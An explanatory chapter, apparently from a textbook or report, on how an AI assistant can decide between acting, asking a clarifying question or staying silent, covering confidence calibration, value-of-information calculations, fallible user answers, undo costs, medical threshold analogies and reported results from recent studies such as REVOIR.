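Liu and colleagues measured the mismatch with the *expected calibration error*. They sorted cases into bins by stated probability, took the gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency in each bin, and averaged the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases. The error was 0.336, so the stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 34 percentage points on average.

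The changed mix explains only part of this. The training labels came from tasks suggested in the dataset, while the test labels came from a language model judge. By the judge's standard, only 55% of the training events called for help. A designer therefore has to match the definition of "wanted" as well as the proportions.

Liu and colleagues then tried *temperature scaling*, which divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant (here 3.27), pulling every probability towards 0.5. A stated 0.9 becomes 0.66, but 0.5 stays at 0.5, so the method can't fix probabilities that are too high across the whole range. The error fell only to 0.227.

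### How reliable a language model's confidence is

An assistant built on a language model doesn't need a separate classifier to estimate a probability. The model can state one, or the designer can run it several times and count how often the answers agree. If the model interprets the colleague's message as proposing Thursday at three in eight of ten runs, the sampled confidence is 0.8. But a model that misreads "next Thursday" the same way in all ten runs gets a confidence of 1, so agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. Repeated runs also multiply the cost and delay of every step.

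The recent tests in simulated environments and on programming tasks mostly use stated confidence. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 programming tasks. A second agent, built on the same model, then reviewed each finished attempt and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average stated chance | Actual success rate | Ranking score |
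|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The ranking score, known as AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would score 0.5, so these estimates barely distinguished successes from failures.

Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For GPT, *Platt scaling* lowered the error far more, to 0.01. This statistical correction fits a curve that maps stated probabilities to observed frequencies. The corrected estimates still separated successes from failures poorly, because the correction doesn't change how the cases are ranked.

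An assistant with estimates like these would be safe but not very useful. If it correctly gave every message a probability of about 0.8, it would ask every time because it couldn't tell when to act or stay silent.

The tasks were hard, much more so than booking a meeting, and there is less room for overconfidence on tasks where an assistant nearly always succeeds. The estimates also cover only whether the work was done correctly, not whether the user wanted it.

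Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, separates uncertainty about the request from uncertainty about the action. At each step, the agent writes down how incomplete the request seems, from 0 to 1, and how confident it is in its next action. If the incompleteness score reaches 0.5, the agent must ask. A single confidence score could be low because the request is vague or because the task is difficult, and a question would only help if the request is vague.

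Matsnev tested five models on simulated household and shopping tasks after removing details from half of the requests, leaving instructions such as "put a mug somewhere". On the household tasks, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 73% higher than with a single confidence score. The results varied a lot between tasks. GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on 48% of the incomplete household requests, compared with 26% when it gave a single score, but on only 11% of the incomplete shopping requests.

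GPT-5.1's confidence scores for its actions were too high on every benchmark, with calibration errors between 0.24 and 0.66. Matsnev concludes that such scores can help rank cases but need recalibration before anyone treats them as probabilities. The score for incompleteness is even further from a probability. The prompt describes what 0, 0.5 and 1 mean, and Matsnev tested the score as a trigger for asking and as a predictor of task success, but did not test whether about 30% of the requests scored 0.3 were incomplete. A designer therefore can't treat a score of 0.3 as a 30% chance in an expected-utility calculation.

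The base rate matters here too. Half of Matsnev's requests were incomplete, and when the model GLM-4.7 asked a question in the shopping test, the request was incomplete 69% of the time. If only one request in ten were incomplete and the model still asked at the same rates on complete and incomplete requests, that share would fall to about 20%, and the rest of its questions would be needless.

Giving a model more to read may not improve its estimate of whether an action is wanted. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but rarely ask for clarification when they have to answer it. Retrieved documents made them less likely to ask, whether or not the question was ambiguous. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools such as web search systematically made agents overconfident. An assistant that searches old emails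 before deciding may likewise become more confident without becoming more accurate, although neither paper tested this. A designer can at least have the model judge whether a request is ambiguous in a separate step before starting the task.

Training can improve stated confidence. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model according to how well its confidence at each step matched the final result. The main part of the reward is 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. On average, this part is highest when c equals the true chance of success. If that chance is 0.8, stating 0.8 gives an average of 0.84, while stating 1 gives 0.80.

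In a simulated household, the training reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent became better at recognising from the first step which tasks it would fail, but it was less good at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. In tests on recorded runs in two of three environments, a predictor using only the step number and output length did at least as well as the trained confidence. Hathidara used small models in simulated environments, so the result shows that training on outcomes can work, but not how accurate a commercial assistant would become.

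### What an overconfident estimate costs

How much calibration matters depends on H. Suppose the user gives wrong actions a failure weight of 5, so H is 100 and the ask–act threshold is 0.99. The assistant assigns a probability of 0.99 to each message in a group, but the user wants the booking in only 95% of them. Acting is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 weighted minutes per message, while asking is worth 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5. If the assistant acts, its overconfidence loses the user an average of 4 weighted minutes per message.

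With a failure weight of 1, the same mistake would not leave her worse off, because acting and asking are equally good at a probability of 0.95. In general, asking is better than acting by (1 − p)H − q, where p is the true probability. The table shows this difference for messages with a stated probability of 0.99. A negative value means acting is better.

| True probability | H = 20 | H = 100 |
|---|---|---|
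| 0.99 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 0.97 | −0.4 | +2 |
| 0.95 | 0 | +4 |
| 0.90 | +1 | +9 |

Lowering the probability that a booking is wanted from 0.99 to 0.95 raises the number of wrong bookings from one in a hundred to five. Hathidara achieved a calibration error of just under 0.12 after training, which is larger than the gap between 0.95 and certainty. That figure is an average over all levels of confidence, and the error at high confidence may be smaller or larger, so a designer should check calibration separately for cases close to the ask–act threshold.

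An estimate that is too low does less harm at this threshold, because the user loses at most a minute to an extra question.

*PRISM* shows that a threshold derived from the costs of errors can perform worse than a fixed one when the probabilities are poor. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, an untrained model offered help in 92% of the cases where it was wanted, and 72% of its offers were right. With the derived threshold, those figures fell to 39% and 60%.

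Here the cost-based threshold produced more missed help and a larger share of false alarms, rather than trading one for the other, so no choice of costs would make it the better rule. *PRISM* attributes the result to noisy, uncalibrated probabilities. Recalibrating the model's probabilities after training raised the share of correct offers from 75% to 77%.

### How much evidence a high probability needs

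Before an assistant acts at a threshold of 0.99, its designer needs evidence that fewer than 1% of such actions are wrong. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. So the designer needs about 300 cases without an error to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%. If there is one error, the designer needs about 470 cases in total.

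| Ask–act threshold | H, if q is 1 | Cases needed without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 59 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 299 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 2,995 |

The number of tests required grows in proportion to H, so a reliable estimate is hardest to get for the actions that most need one. Tests of the usual size are too small. Even if all 100 of Kaddour and colleagues' tasks had succeeded, the error rate could still have been 3%.

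The cases should also come from the messages on which the assistant would act, since a perfect record on obvious requests is weak evidence of accuracy on borderline ones. Three hundred invitations to the same weekly meeting provide much less evidence than invitations to 300 different meetings. A user who receives 200 suitable messages a year would need a year and a half to supply enough. Pooling cases from many users is faster, but it measures the assistant's average accuracy, which may not hold for a user with unusual habits.

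Someone also has to decide whether each action was wanted. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) points out that every labelled run of an agent requires computation, tool use and human evaluation, which makes such data scarce. Language models are cheaper judges, but they are not accurate enough to establish that an assistant is wrong in fewer than 1% of cases. The panel of three models in *PRISM* agreed with people in only 89% of the cases checked.

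### Recalibrating, allowing for doubt and asking

The first remedy is to recalibrate the probabilities on *held-out* cases, meaning cases that played no part in training. These should have the same mix of wanted and unwanted actions as real use. If log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, the corrections described above all have the same form:

corrected log-odds = a × stated log-odds + b

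The base-rate correction for LookOut leaves a at 1 and sets b to −2.2, the logarithm of 1/9. Temperature scaling changes a and leaves b at 0. Platt scaling fits both, so it can correct estimates that are too extreme as well as those that are too high overall. It needs enough cases to fit two numbers reliably, but a designer who knows only the base rate can still make the base-rate correction.

Recalibration gives a best estimate, which may rest on very few cases. To allow for this, the assistant can compare a *lower confidence bound*, rather than the estimate itself, with the ask–act threshold. Suppose the user has said yes to 38 of 40 similar bookings. The observed rate is 0.95, but the 95% lower confidence bound is about 0.85. An assistant with a threshold of 0.95 should keep asking, unless the user has seen the record and told it to go ahead.

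Maximizing expected utility requires the best estimate of the probability, not a lower bound. If every rate between 0 and 1 seemed equally likely at the start, the best estimate after n wanted bookings in a row would be (n + 1)/(n + 2). It would reach 0.99 after 98 bookings, whereas the lower bound needs 299. Using the bound therefore makes the assistant more cautious than the costs alone require, and a designer who has already set a high failure weight should be aware that the bound adds further caution.

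The extra caution still seems worthwhile when deciding whether to act, because the calculation assumes independent cases and correct labels, while real records contain repeated meetings and users who click "yes" without reading. Waiting also loses little, since with H at 100 and a true probability of 0.995, acting is only half a minute better than asking.

The assistant should use the lower bound to decide whether to act, but its best estimate to choose between staying silent and asking. Suppose a message comes from an unfamiliar sender, and the best estimate of the probability that the action is wanted is 0.3, with a lower bound of 0.05. Asking is worth 2 minutes on average, but an assistant that used the lower bound would stay silent. If the assistant can't ask, it should use the lower bound to choose between acting and staying silent.

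An assistant should ask when it has little evidence, as with a new user, a new type of action or a message unlike those in its records, provided its best estimate is high enough to justify a question. Each answer also adds a labelled case from real use, which improves the next estimate. The designer has to choose questions whose answers are worth the interruption. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) does this by simulating the benefit of an answer. The designer also has to keep checking the probabilities after release, because the mix of messages can change.

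## Deciding whether a question is worth its cost

So far the assistant has mostly had one question to ask, whether the user wants the booking, and she has usually answered it correctly. A real assistant can ask many questions, and some would take up the user's time without helping the assistant decide what to do. She may also click the wrong button, and some mistakes are so easy for her to correct that there is no point in asking first. A designer therefore has to work out how much an answer would improve the assistant's next choice.

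### The value of information

The *value of information* is how much an answer improves the assistant's choice on average. To calculate it, the assistant finds its best option after each possible answer, averages the values of those options, weighted by the probability of each answer, and subtracts the value of its best option without an answer. It should ask only if the result is greater than q.

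For the larger meeting, B is 10 minutes, H is 20 and q is 1. If the user answers truthfully, the assistant books the meeting only when she wants it, which is worth 10p minutes on average. What the answer adds depends on what the assistant would have done without it:

- If p is below 0.667, it would have stayed silent, so the answer is worth 10p.
- If p is above 0.667, it would have booked the meeting, so the answer saves her from unwanted bookings and is worth 20(1 − p).

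The answer is therefore worth 5 minutes at p = 0.5, 4 minutes at 0.8 and 0.6 minutes at 0.97. Setting the two expressions equal to 1 gives thresholds of 0.10 and 0.95, as before.

Now suppose the assistant doesn't know whether "the budget" in the colleague's message means this year's or next year's, and considers both equally likely, which is as uncertain as it can be between two possibilities. The same people would meet in the same room at the same time in either case, so the assistant would send the same invitation whatever the answer. Asking would take a minute of the user's time without improving the decision.

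An answer that is relevant to the decision is still worthless if it wouldn't change what the assistant does. Suppose p is 0.8 and the assistant can ask only whether the user has a busy Thursday. A "yes" would lower p to 0.7 and a "no" would raise it to 0.9, and the two answers are equally likely. Both values are above the threshold of 0.667, so the assistant would book the meeting either way. If the answer instead lowered p to 0.5 a third of the time and otherwise raised it to 0.95, the assistant would stay silent after the discouraging answer, and the question would be worth about 1.7 minutes.

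*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* includes a short proof of the general rule that an answer helps only if it would make the assistant switch to a different action. Averaged over the possible answers, the assistant's probabilities after asking equal its current ones, so the expected value of sticking with any one action is the same before and after asking.

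A question can be worth asking even when it reveals little about the user's wishes because, as Tang and colleagues point out, the answer can also change what the assistant has permission to do. Suppose the assistant is 99% sure that the user wants an invitation sent to a client, but she has not authorised it to write to people outside the company. Without permission it has to stay silent, so asking is worth 0.99 × 10 − 1 = 8.9 minutes. If it already has permission, it should send the invitation without asking.

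The same calculation helps the assistant choose between questions. In an earlier example, it was 97% sure that the user wanted to meet her colleague and, if she did, 70% sure of the time. Booking at once was worth about 0.4 minutes. Asking whether she wants to meet would add only 0.6 minutes, because the time could still be wrong if she said yes. Asking whether to book Thursday at three would add 6.4 minutes. Since either question would take a minute of her time, only the second is worth asking.

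### Asking until the doubt is small

Many systems instead ask whenever their uncertainty exceeds a set level. A common measure is *entropy*, which for two possibilities ranges from 0 bits when one is certain to 1 bit when both are equally likely. Entropy does not reflect what the assistant will do with the answer or how serious an error would be.

| Question | Uncertainty | Value of a truthful answer |
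|---|---|---|
| Which year's budget? (50–50) | 1 bit | 0 minutes |
| Book it? (p = 0.8) | 0.72 bits | 4 minutes |
| Book it? (p = 0.97) | 0.19 bits | 0.6 minutes |
| Book it? (p = 0.97, H = 100) | 0.19 bits | 3 minutes |

An assistant that asked whenever its uncertainty exceeded 0.5 bits would ask the useless question about the year. It would also send the invitation in the last row without checking, although the benefit of checking is three times the cost.

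No other entropy threshold would fix this, even for a single type of meeting, because entropy is the same at p = 0.06 and p = 0.94. With the original costs, the assistant should stay silent at 0.06 and ask at 0.94.

A limit on uncertainty must also be retuned whenever the cost of a question changes. *Value of Information* tested this on a guessing game in which correctly guessing an animal earned 1 point and correctly guessing a medical diagnosis earned 10. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash played the game with several rules for when to stop asking. The table compares the best of these rules at each cost with a method that calculates the value of each question.

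| Cost of each question | Best alternative rule | Its score | Value-of-information method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Always ask 5 questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

The best alternative rule changed repeatedly as the cost of a question rose, while the value-of-information method needed no tuning. But the method's largest gain, 1.36 points, came at a middling cost, and it did worse than the best alternative at the two highest costs. At a cost of 0.20, it would have done better by never asking. It probably overestimated the value of the answers, since the models' probabilities were less well calibrated for diagnoses than for animals in the same tests.

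Reducing uncertainty can still be a useful goal when nearly everything the assistant might learn affects what it should do. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of an agent doing simulated customer-service tasks. They rewarded a question according to how much the exchange raised the model's probability for the customer's true goal. The agent's average success rate rose from 15.4% without questions to 17.8%. When they instead rewarded questions that a judge rated highly, the success rate fell to 13.2%. The method may have worked in customer service because most details of a customer's goal determine what the agent has to do.

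*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) measures uncertainty about the action instead of the goal. Its assistant remembers the user's preferences, and when it reads a statement that contradicts one, it can keep the old preference, add a new one, narrow or replace the old one, set the statement aside, or ask. It asks when the entropy of its probabilities for these six options exceeds a limit, set to allow at most one question in twelve interactions. This avoids questions about details that don't affect the choice, but the limit is the same whether a mistake would be trivial or serious.

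### Thresholds for answers that may be wrong

Let r be the probability that a user who wants the action says yes, and f the probability that a user who doesn't want it says yes. If she always answers correctly, r is 1 and f is 0. Suppose the assistant acts on a yes and stays silent otherwise. Asking is then worth:

p × rB − (1 − p) × fH − q

The first term is the gain from wanted actions that she approves, and the second is the loss from unwanted ones that she approves by mistake. Comparing this with the value of silence, which is 0, and the value of acting, pB − (1 − p)H, gives:

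silence–ask = (fH + q) / (rB + fH)

ask–act = [(1 − f)H − q] / [(1 − r)B + (1 − f)H]

With r = 0.95 and f = 0.05, the formulas give the silence–ask threshold of 0.19 found earlier for the larger meeting and an ask–act threshold of 18/19.5 ≈ 0.92. The range in which the assistant should ask shrinks at both ends because an answer that may be wrong is worth less. At p = 0.667, where information is most valuable, the answer is worth 6 minutes instead of 6.67.

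If H is 100, the silence–ask threshold is 0.41, also as before, and the ask–act threshold is 0.98.

The two kinds of wrong answer affect the thresholds differently. The next table adds a user who approves half of the bookings she doesn't want, perhaps because she clicks "yes" without reading, and another who ignores half of the questions about bookings she does want.

| How the user answers | r | f | Silence–ask | Ask–act |
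|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always correctly | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Wrongly 5% of the time | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.92 |
| Approves half of unwanted bookings | 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Ignores half of the questions about wanted bookings | 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.76 |

Users who approve bookings carelessly mainly affect the lower threshold. The assistant shouldn't ask them about meetings they probably don't want, because they may say yes anyway. Users who ignore questions mainly affect the upper threshold, since each ignored question leaves a wanted meeting unbooked. The assistant should more often book meetings for these users without asking.

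A designer can estimate both figures from an assistant's records. Bookings the user approves and then cancels suggest f is too high, and meetings she books by hand after ignoring a question suggest r is too low. Neither sign is conclusive, because she may have changed her mind. Showing her the finished invitation could lower f, since she would see what she was approving.

Hossain and colleagues prove a simpler rule for when both kinds of wrong action have the same cost and the user gives both kinds of wrong answer equally often. If each error counts as a loss of 1, asking is worthwhile when the cost of the question plus the probability of a wrong answer is less than the probability of choosing wrongly without asking. With a question cost of 0.1 and wrong answers 5% of the time, the assistant should ask when p is between 0.15 and 0.85. The two formulas above give the same range when B and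 H are both 1.

### The same thresholds in medicine

The two thresholds for doctors mentioned earlier come from Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Their "testing" threshold corresponds to the silence–ask threshold, and their "test-treatment" threshold to the ask–act threshold.

In medicine, a test takes the place of the user's answer. Its *sensitivity* (the share of ill patients who test positive) corresponds to r, and its *specificity* (the share of healthy patients who test negative) corresponds to 1 − f. When q is 0, the two formulas for fallible answers become the ones that *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* gives for tests.

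In the meeting example, a question that takes no time and that users answer wrongly 5% of the time would be worth asking when p is between 0.095 and 0.974. Outside that range, the assistant should do the same thing whatever the answer. At p = 0.09, a yes would raise the probability only to 0.65, still too low to act on. If the question takes a minute, the range narrows to between 0.19 and 0.92. At p = 0.15, a yes would be convincing enough to act on, but asking would gain the user only about 0.6 minutes on average, less than the minute it takes. Likewise, according to the review of tuberculosis, a costly or harmful test may not be worth doing when the probability of disease is only just above the testing threshold.

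The review also describes a South African study that used imaginary patients with HIV who might have tuberculosis. From the participants' decisions, the researchers estimated the probability of tuberculosis above which treatment is better than no treatment, and then calculated the thresholds for a rapid molecular test.

| Hospital patient | Treat, if no test is available | Start testing | Treat without testing |
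|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 79.6% | 8.2% | 97% |
| Unstable | 3.4% | 0.08% | 23% |

The test is equally accurate for both patients, but a false negative is more dangerous for the unstable one, so doctors should treat that patient at once on much weaker evidence.

An assistant should do something similar when failing to help would lose the user a lot of time. If B were 100 minutes instead of 10, with H at 20 and 5% of answers wrong, the ask–act threshold would fall from 0.92 to 0.75. If answers were always truthful, the threshold would stay at 0.95 for either value of B, because a user who wanted the booking would always approve it.

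Health workers' own thresholds can be far from the calculated ones. In a study of 28 health workers in Rwanda, the average participant would have treated a patient for tuberculosis only if the probability of disease was above 52.5%. The threshold calculated from their own estimates of benefit and harm was 2.8%, or 11.9% if the calculation included cost and regret. The odds at 52.5% are about 38 times the odds at 2.8%, so they behaved as if unnecessary treatment were about 38 times as bad, relative to the benefit of necessary treatment, as their estimates of benefit and harm implied.

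The review suggests that doctors may mind causing harm more than failing to prevent it, and that the calculation may leave out things they reasonably care about.

Pauker and Kassirer's formulas treat test results as either positive or negative, although many tests give graded results. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that this simplification leads doctors to test too little, because the best cutoff for a positive result depends on how likely the disease was before the test.

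Users also give graded answers, but an assistant that offers only "yes" and "no" buttons can't tell how sure they are. Suppose a user who wants the booking gives a firm yes 70% of the time, a hesitant yes 25% and a no 5%, while one who doesn't want it gives these answers 1%, 4% and 95% of the time. If the assistant treats every yes alike, r is 0.95 and f is 0.05, so it should ask only when p is above 0.19. If it acts only on a firm yes when p is low, asking becomes worthwhile at about 0.17. The difference is small here, but it would be larger if more of the mistaken approvals were hesitant.

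### Undo and correction

If the user can reverse a wrong booking, H is the time that takes her. Suppose she can cancel it in 2 minutes, before anyone else sees the invitation. If she answers questions truthfully, the ask–act threshold falls to 1 − 1/2, or 0.5, so the assistant should book the meeting even if she is only slightly more likely to want it than not. If cancelling takes 1 minute, B and H are the same as in the earlier example of suggesting a web page. Asking is then never best, and the assistant should book whenever p is above about 0.09.

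This depends on the user noticing the mistake in time. If she misses it, the invitation goes out and she loses the full 20 minutes.

| Wrong bookings she cancels in time | Average loss (H) | Ask–act threshold |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2 minutes | 0.50 |
| 90% | 3.8 minutes | 0.74 |
| Half | 11 minutes | 0.91 |
| None | 20 minutes | 0.95 |

The user may also have to check every booking to catch every mistake. If each check takes half a minute, acting on a wanted booking saves her only half a minute compared with asking, and the ask–act threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75. An undo button therefore helps most when she would notice the mistake without checking, for instance because the booking appears in a calendar she already has open.

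A correction can be more useful than an undo because it tells the assistant what to do instead. Suppose the user certainly wants a meeting booked, but the assistant is only 70% sure of the time. Booking it correctly saves her 10 minutes, and answering a question takes her one, so asking first saves her 9. If the assistant books the more likely time and she can correct a mistake in 2 minutes, she saves 10 minutes with 70% probability and 8 minutes otherwise, an average of 9.4. The assistant should act first, because she would have to answer a question every time but makes a correction only when the assistant is wrong. If a correction took more than 3.3 minutes, asking would be better.

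### REVOIR

REVOIR, which *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* introduced in September 2026, uses a language model to make these comparisons when a request has many possible meanings. In its question-answering version, it works as follows:

1. The model lists up to five things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation so far. REVOIR scales the scores to add up to 1 and uses them as probabilities.
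2. The model writes the reply it would give now and rates how well that reply would serve each possible meaning. The average rating, weighted by the probabilities, is the value of acting.
3. The model drafts five questions. For each one, it plays a user with each possible meaning in turn and answers the question. REVOIR updates its probabilities after each simulated answer and rates the reply it would then give. The average rating, minus the cost of the messages, is the value of asking.
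4. REVOIR asks the best question if that is worth more than acting. Otherwise it gives its reply.

If the user can correct a reply, REVOIR also simulates the correction and adds the value of a second attempt to the value of acting. It treats a correction as more likely when no single meaning stands out.

The researchers tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. One is who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, with no version specified. A language model played the user, and another scored the final answer from 0 to 1. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, with the highest limits on message length. The "information gain" version of REVOIR picks the questions that most reduce its uncertainty.

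| Method | Questions, final reply | Score | Questions + corrections, if allowed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 5.6 | 0.553 | 2.6 + 1.3 | 0.562 |
| Information gain | 9.1 | 0.536 | 8.5 + 1.7 | 0.556 |
| Ask until entropy is low | 3.9 | 0.522 | 9.9 + 2.0 | 0.541 |
| Model decides for itself | 3.8 | 0.541 | 4.5 + 0.6 | 0.568 |
| Never ask | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |

When the user could correct replies, REVOIR asked fewer than half as many questions as before and interrupted her less overall, even counting the corrections. The methods based on uncertainty still asked many questions because they could not compare a question with a later correction.

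The differences in score are small, though. When users could make corrections, letting the model decide for itself scored slightly higher than REVOIR, but the model interrupted about one more time per conversation. With tighter limits on message length and no corrections, REVOIR scored nearly the same as the model deciding for itself with half the questions (0.537 with 1.9 questions, against 0.541 with 3.8), but it had to process about four times as much text.

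REVOIR did better with larger models. With GPT-5.4-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, it scored higher than every method that let the model decide for itself when the reply was final. The uncertainty-based methods came close to its scores, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

The other test was ADAPT, a simulated kitchen in which an assistant prepares meals for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Without examples, REVOIR satisfied about half of the preferences, roughly as many as an assistant that always asks, but it asked only one eleventh as many questions. When its prompt included the preferences of other users, it satisfied 56% for new users and 59% for users it had seen. A model trained to ask questions in this kitchen satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR.

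With those examples, REVOIR also beat the assistant that always asks by about 6 percentage points. Choosing when to ask can't easily explain this, because an assistant that always asks should learn at least as much. REVOIR probably gained more from how it interpreted the answers and from its examples of other users' preferences.

Neither test gave much weight to the user's time. In the main question-answering test, messages carried no penalty unless they exceeded 100 words for the assistant or 50 for the user. In the kitchen test, a question lowered the score by 0.0005 on a scale where satisfying every preference scored 1. A designer who wants REVOIR to account for the user's attention would have to replace these figures with a measured q.

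More reasoning did not make the models better at deciding when to ask. The researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, letting it decide whether to ask a question. Above the "low" setting it asked very few questions, and its scores improved only slightly and inconsistently. They suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to write a better answer, not to consider whether it had understood the request. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. A designer therefore can't count on a higher reasoning setting to correct a model that asks too little.

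All of these results come from simulated users. Nine people checked the simulation by reading past conversations and judging whether the final answer would have satisfied them. Their judgments matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 cases. But they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected, so real people may correct an assistant less often than the simulated user does. When people preferred one of two answers, the automatic scoring matched their preference in 41 of 57 cases.

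The researchers also made the simulated user give a dismissive reply, such as "Just go with your best guess", to 20% of requests for clarification. REVOIR still had the highest scores when replies were final. Such replies give the assistant no information, which is like a lower r, but they don't mislead it. The test is therefore weak evidence about users who approve things they don't want, the more dangerous error when an assistant sends invitations or spends money.

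An assistant can sometimes avoid asking a question by covering several possibilities in its answer. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered the question about Santa, it listed the actors from several versions of the film. When the model used more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than the methods that asked questions. But the scoring did not penalise length, and a user might not want to read four answers to find one. This approach also doesn't work when the assistant has to choose one option, such as a time for a meeting it is booking.

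### How people choose between asking and acting

People face the same choice between asking, guessing and covering everything. In the first experiment of *Act or Clarify?*, 125 participants imagined situations such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. They could list every drink, list only the soft drinks or only the cocktails, or ask what the customer wanted. The researchers varied the length of the menu and whether customers usually preferred one kind of drink.

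With a long menu, participants asked more often when they didn't know which kind the customer preferred. With a short menu, not knowing made no clear difference to how often they asked, but it made them list everything on the menu more often.

The researchers explained these choices with *expected regret*, the average difference in value between the best action with full knowledge and the best action now. It equals the value of a truthful answer before subtracting the cost of the question. In their model, a list that matches the customer's preference is worth 1, a list of the wrong kind is worth 0, and a complete list is worth 1 minus the effort of giving it. People become gradually more likely to ask as expected regret rises, rather than switching from acting to asking at an exact threshold.

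The researchers estimated from the participants' choices that the effort of a complete list averaged 0.32 for a long menu and 0.11 for a short one.

| Menu and customer | Best reply without asking | Expected regret | Chance of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, preference unknown | Complete list | 0.32 | 62% |
| Long, preference likely | Matching list | 0.17 | 49% |
| Short, preference unknown | Complete list | 0.11 | 44% |
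| Short, preference likely | Complete list | 0.11 | 44% |

With a short menu, listing every drink is the best reply whether or not the bartender knows the customer's preference, so knowing it would save the same small effort in both cases. The model failed to predict some results, including that participants unsure of the customer's preference would tend to choose the kind of drink mentioned last.

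The second experiment was closer to an assistant's situation because its 120 participants had to decide whether to carry out an instruction. In one scenario, a friend asks for a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. In another, a mistake would mean breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to take each possible action.

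A little uncertainty raised the rating for asking by about 20 points compared with none, but more uncertainty did not raise it further. The rating for asking rose by only about 4.5 points (95% interval 0.4 to 8.5) when errors had worse consequences. The rating for acting at once fell by about 26 points with a little uncertainty and by another 8 with more.

The first doubt raised the rating for asking by 19 points when a mistake was minor and by 21 when it was serious. People were therefore nearly as ready to ask about a cabinet as about a door they might destroy. By the arithmetic above, someone who can open a second cabinet in a moment should usually try one without asking.

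Perhaps asking a friend takes so little effort that the participants were right to do it. The researchers did not vary how much effort asking took, so we can't tell from the experiments. The participants also rated imagined situations in which they would do the asking, whereas an assistant's user has to answer. An assistant that copied their habits would ask at the first sign of doubt, even when the user could correct a mistake faster than she could read the question.

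## Choosing the moment and limiting the number of questions

The thresholds are calculated as if each message were the only one of the day. For the larger meeting, a question is worth asking whenever p is between 0.10 and 0.95, and a busy inbox could easily contain twenty such messages. But the cost of a question (q) was set at 1 minute for a single question. By the twentieth, the user may be irritated, slower to return to her work and more likely to click "yes" without reading.

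Suppose p is 0.3 for each of the twenty messages, so each answer is worth 3 minutes, and each question loses her a quarter of a minute more than the one before. If the first question gains her a net 2 minutes, the ninth gains her nothing, and every question after that loses her time.

| Questions asked | Total gain if q stays at 1 | Total gain if q grows |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 minutes | 6.5 minutes |
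| 8 | 16 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 12 | 24 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| 20 | 40 minutes | −7.5 minutes |

An assistant that always sets q to 1 asks all twenty questions and calculates that they will save her 40 minutes, but she ends up worse off than if it had stayed silent all day.

### The value of waiting

The earlier calculations gave silence a value of 0, which leaves out the assistant's option to watch a little longer and step in later. Tang and colleagues include this option in the value of silence, so the assistant should ask or act immediately only if that is worth more than waiting and then choosing well.

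Suppose p is 0.5 and the user has started typing a reply to her colleague. In two minutes the assistant will be able to read it. The reply is equally likely to raise p to 0.98 or lower it to 0.02. If she wants the meeting, the delay loses her 0.4 minutes on average, because someone else may take the room.

| Option now | Calculation | Value in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 | −5 |
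| Ask | 0.5 × 10 − 1 | +4 |
| Wait, then act or stay silent | 0.5 × 9.4 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 × 0.4 | +4.5 |

Waiting is best here, although p is well inside the range for asking. Her reply serves as an answer that takes none of her time, but it comes later and is slightly less reliable. She loses 0.3 minutes on average to the unreliability and 0.2 to the delay, less in total than the minute a question takes. If she always answers truthfully, waiting can be better than asking by at most q, because no observation could be more informative than her answer. Waiting therefore matters most when a question would lose her a lot of time. If she were concentrating and a question lost her 4 minutes, asking would be worth only 1 minute, while waiting would still be worth 4.5.

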